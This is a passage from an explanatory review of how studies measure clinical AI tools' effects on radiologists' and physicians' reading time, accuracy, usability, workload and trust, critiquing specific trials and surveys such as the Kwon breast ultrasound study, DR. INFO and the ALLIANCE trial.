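Logs from the reading software are the most exact source of timing data and need no observer, but they don't separate time spent thinking from interruptions such as phone calls. For one radiologist in Kwon and colleagues' study, the middle half of the unaided reading times ranged from 4 to 40 seconds, which could be explained by hard cases or interruptions.

Hospital record systems store the times at which a scan arrives and its report becomes final. These records cover every patient, but the interval between the two times includes gaps in the working day. Wenderott and colleagues list a Swiss study that used such records and found an average "reading time" of 85 minutes, with a standard deviation of 282 minutes. Most of that time must have been something other than reading, since one CT scan does not take 85 minutes to read.

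*Chest CT AI Software Facilitates Nearly 15 Percent Reduction in Reporting Time* (Hall, 2026) describes a study of routine practice that covered 39,323 chest CT examinations at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, from the year before and the year after the hospital introduced software for lung nodules. According to AuntMinnie's *AI cuts chest CT reporting time*, the median reporting time fell from 21.3 to 18.2 minutes, and chest radiologists saved 25%. With that many examinations, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the software's effect from that of anything else that changed over the same period.

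An observer with a stopwatch can leave out interruptions but makes people aware that they are being timed. Yoon and colleagues used a stopwatch, and the research assistant's measurements in the Singapore mammography study included the time spent filling in the study's form. Of the 33 studies with time measurements in Wenderott and colleagues' review, 17 did not describe how they obtained them.

The weakest way to measure efficiency is to ask clinicians how long they took. *NV-Reason-CT* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that examines chest and abdominal CT scans, explains its reasoning and drafts a report. Two radiologists with more than ten years' experience worked through ten cases and reported their times, which averaged 26.25 minutes without the model and 13.13 minutes with it. The second figure is half the first, allowing for rounding, which may be a coincidence but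 could also come from rough guesses of "about half the time".

The order of work is a bigger problem than the guessing. The radiologists read each scan unaided, had a short distraction, and then reread it with the model's reasoning and a draft report that they could copy and edit. The second reading would have been faster even without the model, because they had interpreted the same scan minutes earlier, so it is impossible to tell from these data how much of the 13 minutes came from the draft.

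Clinicians' estimates of reading time vary widely. In *Reading Times of Common Musculoskeletal MRI Examinations* (2024), 144 radiologists estimated how long they needed to read an MRI of a joint, and the median estimates ranged from 8 to 11 minutes. In 2015, a working group of the Australian and New Zealand college of radiologists had estimated 16 to 18 minutes for the same examinations. If an AI tool seems to save five minutes, the entire difference could come from the choice of baseline estimate.

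### Means, medians and logarithms

Most cases take about the same time to read, but an occasional one takes many times longer. If a radiologist reads five cases in 4, 5, 6, 7 and 90 seconds, the mean is 22.4 seconds and the median, the middle value, is 6. A tool that cuts the slowest case to 20 seconds and doesn't change the others lowers the mean by 63%, to 8.4 seconds, but leaves the median at 6.

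As a compromise, researchers average the logarithms of the times and convert the result back, which gives the geometric mean. In the example, the geometric mean falls from 9.5 to 7.0 seconds, so the slow case counts without dominating. The method also suits tools that save a fixed proportion of the time. A tool that shortens every reading by a fifth saves one second on a five-second case and one minute on a five-minute case, but both are the same change on a logarithmic scale (−0.22 in natural logarithms). A statistical model can then estimate one percentage saving for all cases.

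In the breast ultrasound study, the time saved depends on whether it is measured by the median or the mean. Kwon and colleagues report that the median time per case fell from 6.0 to 3.0 seconds with the software, while the mean fell from 28.0 to 9.5 seconds. The six radiologists' individual medians explain part of the gap between the two measures.

| Radiologist | Years of experience | Median unaided (s) | Median aided (s) | p |
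|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 9.0 | 3.0 | <.001 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.0 | 2.4 | <.001 |
| 3 | 14 | 5.7 | 5.2 | .3 |
| 4 | 38 | 3.6 | 2.7 | <.001 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.6 | 2.0 | <.001 |
| 6 | 1 | 2.1 | 2.2 | .7 |

Radiologist 1 saved six seconds on a typical case, and none of the other five saved as much as one second. Radiologist 1 probably also accounts for most of the unaided mean of 28 seconds. If the other five averaged 8 seconds per case, Radiologist 1 must have averaged 128. Kwon and colleagues left Radiologist 1 out of their chart of reading times because the wide range would have compressed everyone else's times.

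The pooled median of 6.0 seconds also can't be the median of all the unaided readings. Five of the six radiologists had a lower median, and the published quartiles imply that at least 58% of those readings took 5.7 seconds or less. The figure may summarise something else, such as each case's average across the six radiologists. Either way, the claim that reading time halved fits one radiologist and hardly any of the others.

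Kwon and colleagues compared the times with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired times by size and compares the ranks of the gains with those of the losses. One very large saving therefore counts only as the top rank. The test handles skewed data, but it treats readings by the same person as independent. It gives p < .001 on the 1,548 pairs of readings and p = .06 on the six radiologists' medians, which is the fairer comparison.

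*AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (2026) reports that the average time per image fell from 40 to 23 seconds. It also says a Shapiro–Wilk test established that the times followed a normal distribution (a symmetrical bell curve), but the p-values were below 10⁻⁹³, which is evidence against a normal distribution. The mistake didn't affect the conclusion because the researchers then used a Wilcoxon test, which doesn't require normally distributed data.

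The mean is still useful because multiplying it by the number of cases gives the total working time, including slow cases, which a hospital needs to plan its staffing. In *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation* (2026), an experienced neuroradiologist spent 42.9 minutes reporting 30 cases without AI and 27.9 minutes with it, a saving of 35%. The median saving per case was 40%, so using it to estimate the total time saved would have given too high a figure.

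### What the readers have to do

The liver study is the clearest evidence that the result can depend on the task. Yoon and colleagues had three senior and three junior radiologists read CT scans from 277 patients in four sessions, once with the software and once without it under each of two instructions. One instruction was to report every abnormal spot in the liver, including harmless cysts. The other was to report only suspected metastases, meaning cancer that had spread from the bowel.

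| Median seconds per patient, and accuracy for metastases | All lesions, unaided | All lesions, aided | Suspected metastases only, unaided | Suspected metastases only, aided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six radiologists | 38 | 30 | 18 | 17 |
| Seniors | 29 | 24 | 10 | 12 |
| Juniors | 50 | 35 | 38 | 29 |
| Sensitivity | 68.0% | 67.8% | 62.5% | 66.8% |
| Specificity | 82.8% | 83.9% | 89.8% | 89.6% |

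For each lesion they reported, the radiologists had to record its size, its location and how suspicious it looked. About two-thirds of the 989 lesions were not metastases. The software marked the lesions it found and displayed their measurements, which is probably why it saved so much time when the radiologists had to list every lesion. When they reported only suspected metastases, they had much less to write down, and the seniors needed just 10 seconds unaided. With the software, the seniors had a second set of images to look through.

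Yoon and colleagues conclude that the software may raise sensitivity and reduce reading time, but their table suggests that these benefits came mostly from different tasks. Radiologists were eight seconds faster but no more accurate when they reported all lesions, whereas they were more sensitive but only one second faster when they reported suspected metastases. The benefit a hospital can expect would therefore depend on which of these its radiologists report.

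The time saved also depends on the mix of patients. In the Singapore study, 17 radiologists each read mammograms from 500 women, half of whom had cancer. AI reduced the average time per case in every group, and by much more for women without cancer.

| | Consultants | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women without cancer: unaided → aided | 73.1 → 57.5 | 55.5 → 44.6 | 66.7 → 43.4 |
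| Women with cancer: unaided → aided | 88.1 → 83.0 | 60.0 → 55.7 | 73.0 → 56.7 |
| All: unaided → aided | 81.0 → 70.2 | 58.2 → 50.1 | 70.0 → 50.1 |

Since half of the cases were cancers, the study may understate how much time the software would save in screening. Consultants saved 15.6 seconds per woman without cancer and 5.1 seconds per woman with it. If they worked the same way in a clinic with five cancers per 1,000 women, they would save about 15.5 seconds on average, compared with 10.8 in the study.

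The study may also overstate the saving, because the radiologists always used the software second, after six weeks of reading mammograms on the same system and filling in the same form. The junior residents, who had the most to learn, saved the most time. The Singapore team acknowledges that growing familiarity may explain part of the gain. Accuracy didn't suffer. Junior residents' sensitivity rose from 56.9% to 61.6% and their specificity from 94.6% to 96.3%.

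A study led by Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands found no time saving. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, while an eye tracker followed their gaze. The AI software marked suspicious regions and scored them from 1 to 100. The area under the ROC curve rose from 0.93 without the software to 0.97 with it, but the average reading time was 29.4 seconds without it and 30.8 seconds with it (p = .33).

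Eye tracking showed that with the software the radiologists looked directly at 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, and spent 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4 on the regions that contained cancer. Their eyes did not reach the cancer any sooner. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers suggests that low scores helped radiologists move quickly through clearly normal cases and that high scores prompted a second, more careful look. If so, the two effects could offset each other in a set where half the cases are cancers. The software could still save time overall in a screening clinic, where almost every case is normal, but the study did not test this.

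### Speed against accuracy

A shorter reading time means little unless errors are also reported, because clinicians can read faster by looking less carefully, and a bad tool may lead them to do so. A good tool lets them reach the same accuracy sooner, or higher accuracy in the same time, as in the Radboud study.

In the breast ultrasound study, Radiologist 1 saved the most time but made more errors with the software, 51 instead of 44. This specialist caught 125 of the 129 cancers instead of 117, but raised 47 false alarms among the 129 women without cancer instead of 32. One reader's results cannot show whether reading faster caused the extra false alarms, since the software's marks could have caused both. Two of the radiologists with one year's experience improved their accuracy by about ten percentage points but saved less than a second per case.

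In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (2025), inexperienced readers took 164 seconds to check the brain's arteries for bulges with AI and 228 seconds without it. With AI, their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100% and their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, although the fall could be due to chance (p = .20). EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* (2026) summarises a study in which three of five radiologists read chest X-rays 6 to 17 seconds faster with AI, but overall accuracy did not improve.

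Time per correct diagnosis combines speed and accuracy in a single number, so it can improve even when accuracy falls. Suppose a clinician judges 100 cases at 60 seconds each and gets 90 right. That is 6,000 seconds in total, or 67 seconds per correct diagnosis. With a tool, the same clinician takes 45 seconds per case and gets 84 right, which is 4,500 seconds in total, or 54 seconds per correct diagnosis. The time per correct diagnosis falls by 20%, but six more patients get a wrong diagnosis.

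The measure doesn't account for what happens after an error. Suppose a colleague later spends ten minutes sorting out each wrong diagnosis. The total time then rises to 12,000 seconds without the tool, or 133 per correct diagnosis, and to 14,100 seconds with it, or 168 per correct diagnosis. The tool saves 1,500 seconds of diagnosis time but adds six errors, so it increases the hospital's total time if each error takes more than 250 seconds (about four minutes) to correct. This calculation leaves out any harm to patients.

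When disease is rare, a reader who calls everyone healthy scores well on time per correct diagnosis, just as on accuracy. A radiologist who did this at one second per screening mammogram would need barely more than one second per correct diagnosis. It is safer to report time, sensitivity and specificity separately and to state beforehand how much accuracy may be lost to save time.

### What the reviews find

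Wenderott and colleagues reviewed only studies of real clinical work. Of the 33 that measured time, 22 reported a reduction, which was statistically significant in 13. Eight reported no reduction. In the remaining three, clinicians used the AI after their normal reading, which was bound to add time.

The pooled results were less encouraging. AI reduced CT reading time by a combined 0.60 standard deviations, but the difference was not statistically significant. Reviewers use standard deviations to combine studies that measured seconds with studies that measured minutes. The I² statistic, which estimates how much of the variation between studies reflects real differences rather than chance, was 96%. In one American study, reading time for three-dimensional mammograms fell from 64 to 30 seconds with AI, while a Danish resident took 18% longer to read chest CT scans with AI, a difference that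 could be due to chance. Wenderott and colleagues also rated only one of the 45 non-randomised studies in their review as having a low risk of bias.

Another meta-analysis, *Impact of human and artificial intelligence collaboration on workload reduction* (2024), covered 36 studies of image-based diagnosis. Reading time fell by 27.2% (95% confidence interval 18.2% to 36.2%) when the AI's output appeared alongside the case. This is the best single figure available for concurrent use, but the studies again varied widely. The interval is for the average across studies, so a hospital using one particular tool could easily see a result outside it.

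Reviews of a single task are also inconclusive. In October 2026, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* pooled studies of lung nodules on CT. AI as a second reader added 77.5 seconds per case, but the confidence interval ran from 57.5 seconds faster to 212.6 slower. Concurrent use saved 11.4 seconds, with an interval from 499 seconds faster to 476 slower. The second interval is so wide because it rests on two studies, for which the standard method multiplies the standard error by 12.7 instead of about 2. All the studies in the review date from 2010 to 2022, so they provide little evidence about current software.

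For prostate MRI, *Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence* (2025) could not pool reading times because few studies measured them and those that did used inconsistent definitions. In one study AI cut the time from 170 to 66 seconds, in another it cut the time from 157 to 150 seconds, and in a third the time rose from 4.03 to 4.66 minutes. The reviews support the claim that concurrent tools often shorten a reading, but they are not enough to predict how a given tool will affect reading time for a particular task and group of clinicians.

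### Minutes per case and the number of readings

A hospital can also save clinicians' time by reducing reading volume, the number of readings they have to do, even if nobody works any faster. The difference between reading less and reading faster is largest in breast screening programmes where two radiologists read every mammogram. According to *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026), a review of ways to bring AI into such programmes, showing the software's marks alongside the images leaves the number of initial readings unchanged, whereas replacing the second radiologist with software typically halves it.

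Extra arbitration can offset some of that saving. When two readers disagree about a mammogram, a programme usually sends it to arbitration, where a further reader or a panel decides. In the studies that the review tabulates, the effect of replacing the second radiologist with software ranged from a 21% fall in arbitrations to a 305% rise, depending partly on the software's threshold for flagging a mammogram.

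*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) reports that the number of radiologists' readings at two screening centres fell from 91,204 to 45,602, while arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. The software excluded 8.7% of cases, which would still need two radiologists. Counting these, readings fell by about 46%. The researchers estimate that reading time fell by 40%, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as one reading. Applying that assumption directly to their counts gives a fall of about 34%.

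Readings also differ in length, and software usually removes the quick ones. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) measured reading times in Germany. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms that the software had tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those it had left unclassified. When the software raised a warning after a radiologist had judged a mammogram normal, the median was 99 seconds. Easy cases are quick to read even without tags, and the researchers could not time the control group, so it is unknown how much time, if any, the tags saved.

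The German figures allow a rough conversion from readings to minutes. The software tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal, and these took an average of 39 seconds to read, compared with 67 seconds for the rest. If radiologists skipped the examinations tagged normal, they would do 56.7% fewer readings but save only about 43% of the reading time. The 44% fall in readings in the Swedish MASAI trial may also overstate the time saved, because the software chose low-risk mammograms for a single reading, and these may be quicker to read than the rest.

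## What do questionnaires on usefulness, usability and workload measure?

Timing clinicians requires logs or an observer, so many researchers also use a questionnaire, and some use only a questionnaire. Questionnaires can measure perceived usefulness, usability (how easy a tool is to operate) or trust (users' willingness to rely on its output). Clinicians' ratings can't show whether patients do better. For example, a chatbot that presents invented drug doses in a clear layout could score well on all three measures and still harm patients.

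Some questionnaires measure mental workload instead. Clinicians can rate the workload of a task with or without a tool, so researchers can compare the two conditions directly. Usefulness ratings don't allow this comparison because clinicians can only rate a tool they had.

### Davis's scales for usefulness and ease of use

In *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, Davis turned the two beliefs in the technology acceptance model into a questionnaire. Most questionnaires of the time were untested, and nobody knew how the answers related to actual use. Davis's questionnaire has two sets of six statements, which Sauro lists in full in *Measuring Usefulness*. The usefulness statements cover finishing tasks more quickly, performing better, being more productive and more effective, having an easier job, and finding the product useful overall.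 A typical ease-of-use statement is "Learning to operate [this product] would be easy for me." Respondents rate each statement on a seven-point scale from likely to unlikely. Researchers average the six answers in each set, usually after arranging the scale so that 7 is the best rating.

Davis tested the scales on 152 users of four programs. Ratings of usefulness correlated at .63 with people's reported current use of a program and at .85 with their expected future use. The correlations for ease of use were lower, at .45 and .59. Usefulness ratings accounted for about 40% of the variation in reported current use (.63 squared). In 1992, *Perceived Usefulness, Ease of Use, and Usage of Information Technology* replicated the work with voice mail, email and office software.

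These studies support the scales as predictors of acceptance, but with limits that matter in hospitals. Davis's respondents reported their own use, so the scale ratings and the usage figures came from the same people's answers. Office workers could often ignore a program they disliked, whereas a radiologist whose hospital runs software on every scan has less choice. People may also be keen to use a tool that is often wrong.

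The six usefulness statements are close to synonyms. *Artificial intelligence readiness and its influencing factors among newly qualified nurses* rewords them for AI at work and reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.966. Alpha measures how closely the answers to a set of questions rise and fall together, and with six questions this value implies an average correlation of about 0.83 between any two. The nurses could have answered this consistently and still been wrong about their own productivity.

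### One score from ten answers

The System Usability Scale has ten statements. It began at the computer company Digital Equipment, where customers worked through exercises for up to an hour without help (Brooke, 1995, *SUS*). Many were frustrated by the end and unlikely to finish a questionnaire with more than 25 questions, so Brooke wanted a short one. He asked 20 colleagues, from secretaries to programmers, to rate one very easy program and one nearly impossible program on 50 candidate statements, and kept the statements that drew the most extreme answers.

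Respondents answer from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable, and each scores the answer minus 1. The even-numbered statements are unfavourable, and each scores 5 minus the answer. The table shows the calculation for Brooke's example, with the statements shortened.

| Statement | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Would like to use it often | 5 | 4 |
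| 2. Needlessly complex | 4 | 1 |
| 3. Easy to use | 2 | 1 |
| 4. Would need technical support | 1 | 4 |
| 5. Functions fit together well | 2 | 1 |
| 6. Too inconsistent | 3 | 2 |
| 7. Most people would learn it quickly | 2 | 1 |
| 8. Cumbersome | 4 | 1 |
| 9. Felt confident using it | 5 | 4 |
| 10. Had a lot to learn first | 2 | 3 |
| Total | | 22 |

Multiplying the total by 2.5 gives a score of 55 out of 100. This is not a percentage, and 55 is below the average of 68 reported by Adobe. Mixing favourable and unfavourable statements also guards against careless answers, because anyone who ticks the same number for all ten statements scores 50, whichever number it is. Davis's statements are all favourable, so someone could give a tool full marks by ticking the highest number throughout without reading them.

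Brooke's original paper on the System Usability Scale included no formal test of reliability or validity, according to an expert review in the HRI Scale Database, a collection of questionnaires for research on human–robot interaction (*System Usability Scale (SUS)*, 2025). Brooke did find strong correlations, of 0.7 to 0.9, between answers to the chosen statements.

None of the ten statements covers whether the system's output is correct. Arun, Dahlem and colleagues (2025), in *From Insights to Interface*, gave five ophthalmologists a prototype that displayed eye scans with marked areas, suggested diagnoses and confidence scores. The average usability score was 82.5, which the team classes as excellent. However, the suggestions were simulated, not produced by a diagnostic model. The doctor who gave the lowest score, 72.5, asked what the blue box on the scan marked and whether it was always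 accurate. A high score here is good evidence that the layout works, at least for these five people, but it doesn't show whether the system can diagnose correctly.

### Workload, weighted and unweighted

NASA developed the Task Load Index over three years, through more than 40 experiments in laboratories, simulators and aircraft. People rate a task they have just done from 0 to 100 on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. A higher rating is worse on all six scales, so a performance rating of 0 means a perfect result.

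In the full version, respondents also see the six factors in pairs and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. A factor's weight is the number of times it is chosen across the 15 pairs, from 0 to 5. The invented ratings below are for a radiologist who has just read a series of scans.

| Factor | Rating | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 |
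| Time pressure | 60 | 3 |
| Performance | 30 | 2 |
| Effort | 70 | 4 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 |

The raw score, which is the plain average, is 300 ÷ 6 = 50. The weighted score is 970 ÷ 15 = 64.7. It is higher because physical demand, which hardly matters when reading scans, no longer lowers the average. If an AI tool then lowered mental demand from 80 to 65, the raw score would fall by 2.5 points and the weighted score by 5.

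Researchers often skip the weights. According to *Investigating the Task Load* (2025), they justify this by citing the time saved and studies in which the two versions correlated highly. A high correlation means both versions rank tasks in much the same order, but the size of an improvement can still differ between them, as in the example. Studies should therefore state which version they used.

Hart, in *Nasa-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, surveyed 550 studies and concluded that the index reliably detects important differences between experimental conditions. This is good evidence that the index measures how demanding a task feels, but it doesn't show why a task felt easier. A radiologist may report less effort because the software did some of the searching, or because the radiologist stopped checking its work.

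Researchers also use single questions from the index. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 clinicians to rate their mental demand and stress on five-point scales as they diagnosed breast ultrasound images. The clinicians read ten images without AI and then ten with each of four versions of the software. The first version gave only a diagnosis, and the later ones added probabilities, the tumour's location and finally areas of high and low confidence.

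Mental demand barely changed between versions, while stress was 0.39 points higher with the third version than with the first (p = .015). That p-value is above the conservative threshold of about .008 for six comparisons. All the clinicians saw the versions in the same order, so fatigue may explain the higher stress. The published comparison leaves out the unaided images, so it can't show whether any version made the work easier or harder than it was without AI.

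### Trust

The best-known trust questionnaire, often called the Trust in Automation scale, dates from 2000. Jian, Bisantz and Drury built it from words that people associated with trust and distrust. Respondents rate 12 statements on a seven-point scale. Seven are favourable, for example that the system is dependable, and five express distrust, for example that it is deceptive. Researchers usually reverse the scores for the distrust statements and average all 12. The questionnaire was designed for automated systems in general, not medical software.

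Higher usability is always welcome, but higher trust is an improvement only if the tool deserves it. The software in Rezaeian and colleagues' study was 81% accurate, so a clinician who trusted it completely would have accepted a wrong diagnosis in about one case in five. Zhu and colleagues report trust scores for AICare, but readers can't tell whether these are too high or too low without knowing how often participants should have trusted it.

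Rezaeian and colleagues measured trust with one question after each image, on a scale up to 5. When the software showed a confidence score below 90%, trust was 0.16 points lower than when it showed no score (p = .023). They write in their summary that high confidence scores substantially increased trust, but the increase was 0.10 points (p = .169), which is small and could easily be chance.

### Questions written for one study

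Many teams write their own questions. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms during Medical Decision-Making* (2019), a study of software that finds similar images for pathologists, asked how useful the examples had been in helping with diagnosis. A question like this fits the task better than Davis's general statements, but nobody has tested whether people answer it consistently or whether the answers predict anything.

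That team did take two useful precautions. The pathologists rated both the new software and a conventional interface, so the ratings could be compared. The team also called the systems "Version A" and "Version B" and swapped the labels between participants, so that the names didn't reveal which one the researchers hoped would do better. Participants might still have guessed from the features, but this is better than asking people to rate a named product for the company that makes it.

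### DR. INFO: high ratings without a clock

Corga da Silva, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *DR. INFO at the Point of Care*, evaluated DR. INFO, an assistant that uses a language model to answer typed medical questions with cited sources. In October 2025, 25 physicians and four medical students in Portugal used it on five working days within two weeks. In a daily diary, they rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that it had saved them time that day and had helped them improve their clinical decisions. The average ratings were 4.27 for time and 4.16 for decisions.

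Corga da Silva and colleagues did not time the participants, include a comparison group, or check whether DR. INFO's answers were correct. They call the missing accuracy check the study's most significant limitation.

The time rating can't be converted into minutes. All 25 participants who answered a question about decision-support tools already used them at least weekly, so they may have been comparing DR. INFO with one of those tools, a textbook or asking a colleague. A physician who lost 20 minutes and one who neither gained nor lost time would both disagree with the statement. Strong agreement could mean a large saving or complete certainty about a small one. When asked what they liked least, eight of the 16 people who completed the final questionnaire named slow responses. They may still have saved time overall if searching elsewhere would have taken longer.

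Participants also had reasons to respond favorably. All nine authors work for the company that makes DR. INFO, and most diary entries carried the participant's name, so a physician who disliked the product would usually have had to tell its developers openly.

Dropout is another problem, because people who find a tool unhelpful have little reason to keep filling in forms about it. Diary entries fell from 27 on the first day to 12 on the fifth. The average rating barely changed, and Corga da Silva and colleagues describe it as stable, but their test covered only the ten people who filled in the diary on all five days. The published averages and standard deviations imply that on each of the first three days at least one participant rated time saving 1 or 2, and that nobody did on the last two. Either the dissatisfied participants had stopped filling in the diary or they had changed their minds.

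Sixteen of the 29 participants completed the final questionnaire, which asked how likely they were to recommend DR. INFO to a colleague, from 0 to 10. The Net Promoter Score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 0 to 6. Thirteen of the 16 respondents answered 9 or 10 and nobody answered below 7, so the score was 81.2. Corga da Silva and colleagues also calculated that the score would be 44.8 if the 13 who did not respond had all answered 7 or 8, and 0 if they had all answered 6 or less.

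Most answers were also close to the maximum, with 88% of diary entries agreeing or strongly agreeing that DR. INFO had saved time. Ratings were similarly high in *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, where 31 physicians and psychologists used Davis's usefulness statements to rate software that drafts clinical notes. The average was 5.65 out of 7, and 14 of the 31 chose the highest answer for getting tasks done more quickly. Ratings this high leave little room for an improved version to score better, which makes it difficult to distinguish a good tool from an excellent one.

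With so few participants, comparisons between groups of users are mostly guesswork. The four students rated time saving 4.70 on average, and the 12 attending physicians rated it 4.03. Among participants whose role is known, leaving out the students lowers the average only from 4.25 to 4.17, so the students do not account for the high rating. One head of department gave 4.40 for time saving but 2.40 for decisions, which shows that a clinician can find a tool quick without finding it much help.

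### A haemorrhage detector in routine use

*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, June 2026) reports much less favourable survey results. The survey was for radiologists who read scans remotely for a national US network. In their normal work, they used FDA-cleared software that marks suspected bleeding on head CT scans. Sixty-five radiologists, including 23 neuroradiologists, completed the anonymous survey. The response rate is unknown because the paper does not give the number invited.

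The team wrote the survey's 15 statements itself and did not formally validate them. The table lists nine of them, in shortened form, with the share of respondents who agreed or strongly agreed with each.

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| False alarms are rare enough to be acceptable | 18.5% |
| The tool identifies most haemorrhages | 32.3% |
| The tool rarely misses important haemorrhages | 43.1% |
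| The tool has shortened my reading time per scan | 10.8% |
| Extra time spent on false alarms outweighs the benefits | 33.8% |
| I trust the tool when it agrees with me | 50.8% |
| I trust the tool when it conflicts with my first impression | 3.1% |
| I look less thoroughly when the tool finds nothing | 6.2% |
| I would recommend that we keep using it | 29.2% |

The results are poor, but slightly less so than they first appear. Neutral answers are counted with disagreement, so we can't conclude that 89% noticed no time saving. Del Gaizo and colleagues chose the statement about time spent on false alarms as their main measure in advance, and two-thirds of the radiologists did not endorse it. Neuroradiologists endorsed it more often than the others (12 of 23 versus 10 of 42, p = .03), perhaps because specialists need less help finding a haemorrhage.

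The answers about trust are the most informative. If radiologists trust the tool only when it agrees with them, it can reassure them but will seldom correct their mistakes. Del Gaizo and colleagues warn against treating the 6.2% as a measure of actual behaviour, since few professionals like to admit, even anonymously, that they look less carefully.

The radiologists answered anonymously, so they had little reason to flatter anyone, and the authors declare no conflicts of interest. But this survey has the opposite weakness to the DR. INFO pilot, because people who are annoyed by a tool may be more likely to answer a survey about it. Without a response rate, nobody can judge how much this affected the results. The survey also relied on memory and opinion, so its evidence of time lost is no stronger than the Portuguese diaries' evidence of time saved.

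The two results are compatible because clinicians use the tools differently. Physicians open DR. INFO when they have a question, so their ratings reflect times when they wanted help. The haemorrhage detector analyses scans the radiologist has to read anyway, and its false alarms create extra work. The Portuguese participants had also volunteered to try a new product, whereas the radiologists were rating software that their employer had already installed.

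### Problems that only users can report

Surveys are weak evidence about speed and accuracy, but they are often the easiest way to find out why a tool disappoints. In the haemorrhage survey, seven comments were about results that arrived late or not at all. A laboratory study in which an assistant runs the software beforehand, such as Yoon and colleagues' liver study, cannot reveal these problems.

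Some burdens arise outside the reading itself. Three comments described extra consultations or second-guessing after false alarms. Five raised legal worries, and 32.3% of the radiologists felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the software. One radiologist wrote that the software could "frame" them. A radiologist with this worry might order another scan to be safe, and an accuracy table would not show why.

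Users can also tell developers what to fix. The radiologists blamed many false alarms on calcium deposits and on image artefacts from movement or from the skull. Of the 16 people who completed DR. INFO's final questionnaire, six found its answers too general and four thought it misunderstood their questions. The ophthalmologists in Arun and colleagues' study wanted a marker showing where the software had measured fluid in the eye, and one wanted space to write a line explaining why they had rejected a suggestion.

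Several radiologists said the detector was of limited value because the haemorrhages it found were mostly obvious. Standalone accuracy doesn't capture this, since each detection counts towards the software's sensitivity even though an experienced radiologist would have seen the haemorrhage anyway. A few radiologists suggested using the software to move scans with suspected bleeding to the front of the queue, because even an obvious haemorrhage is worth finding early.

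## Do clinicians' impressions match their measured performance?

To check clinicians' impressions, researchers have to collect ratings and score the answers in the same study. Three randomised trials from 2026 did both. Participants liked the AI tool in all three trials but were more accurate with it in only two.

### Faster with Prof. Valmed, but no more accurate

Kremer, Knitza and colleagues posted a preprint on the ALLIANCE trial to medRxiv in August 2026. They tested Prof. Valmed, a language model that retrieves medical sources before it answers. It has been sold in the European Union as a certified medical product since 2025.

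The cases came from rheumatology, the specialty that treats diseases of the joints and many disorders of the immune system. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) lists the three diagnoses, all rare: Cogan syndrome (inflammation of the eyes and inner ear), dermatomyositis (inflammation of muscle and skin) and familial Mediterranean fever (an inherited disease with recurring fevers). Physicians read a short description of a patient, such as a 61-year-old man with tinnitus, hearing loss, joint pain, blurred vision and red eyes, and named up to three possible diagnoses.

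The team recruited 82 physicians from seven hospitals in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists, and randomly assigned them to use Prof. Valmed or their usual resources. The second group could consult anything except language models, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Evaluation of a Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model as a Diagnostic Copilot*. All the physicians answered, consulted their assigned support and answered again. Assessors who did not know which group each physician was in marked the answers. The main measure was how often the physicians' top choice was correct.

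Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) gives the accuracy before support. The p-values compare the two groups of physicians.

| Measure | With Prof. Valmed | With usual resources | Prof. Valmed alone | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice correct, before support | 22.2% | 23.3% | | |
| First choice correct, after support | 33.3% | 35.0% | 33.3% | .979 |
| Correct diagnosis among three, after support | 49.2% | 39.2% | 47.6% | .291 |
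| Seconds per case | 94 | 206 | | <.001 |

Prof. Valmed more than halved the time per case but did not measurably improve first-choice accuracy. Physicians who searched in their usual way gained as much as those who used the AI tool. The percentages are consistent with 42 physicians using the tool and 40 working without it, who would have made 126 and 120 readings. Each group would then have had 28 correct first choices before using the tool or searching, and 42 afterwards.

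The tool in ALLIANCE most likely didn't help because it had little to add. On its own it was right 33.3% of the time, slightly less often than the physicians who used other resources. Goh and colleagues also found no significant benefit for physicians, but their language model did better alone than either group of physicians. A better model might have helped in ALLIANCE, whereas Goh and colleagues' physicians already had a good model and did not get the benefit of it, so developers would need to respond differently to the two results.

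The trial can't rule out a moderate effect on accuracy in either direction. If we treat all 246 readings as independent, which is only roughly right, the 95% confidence interval for first-choice accuracy runs from about 14 points worse with the tool to 10 points better. The ten-point advantage in top-three accuracy could also be due to chance, although the ALLIANCE team lists a broader set of possible diagnoses among the tool's likely benefits. Saving nearly two minutes per case would be valuable if accuracy really is equal.

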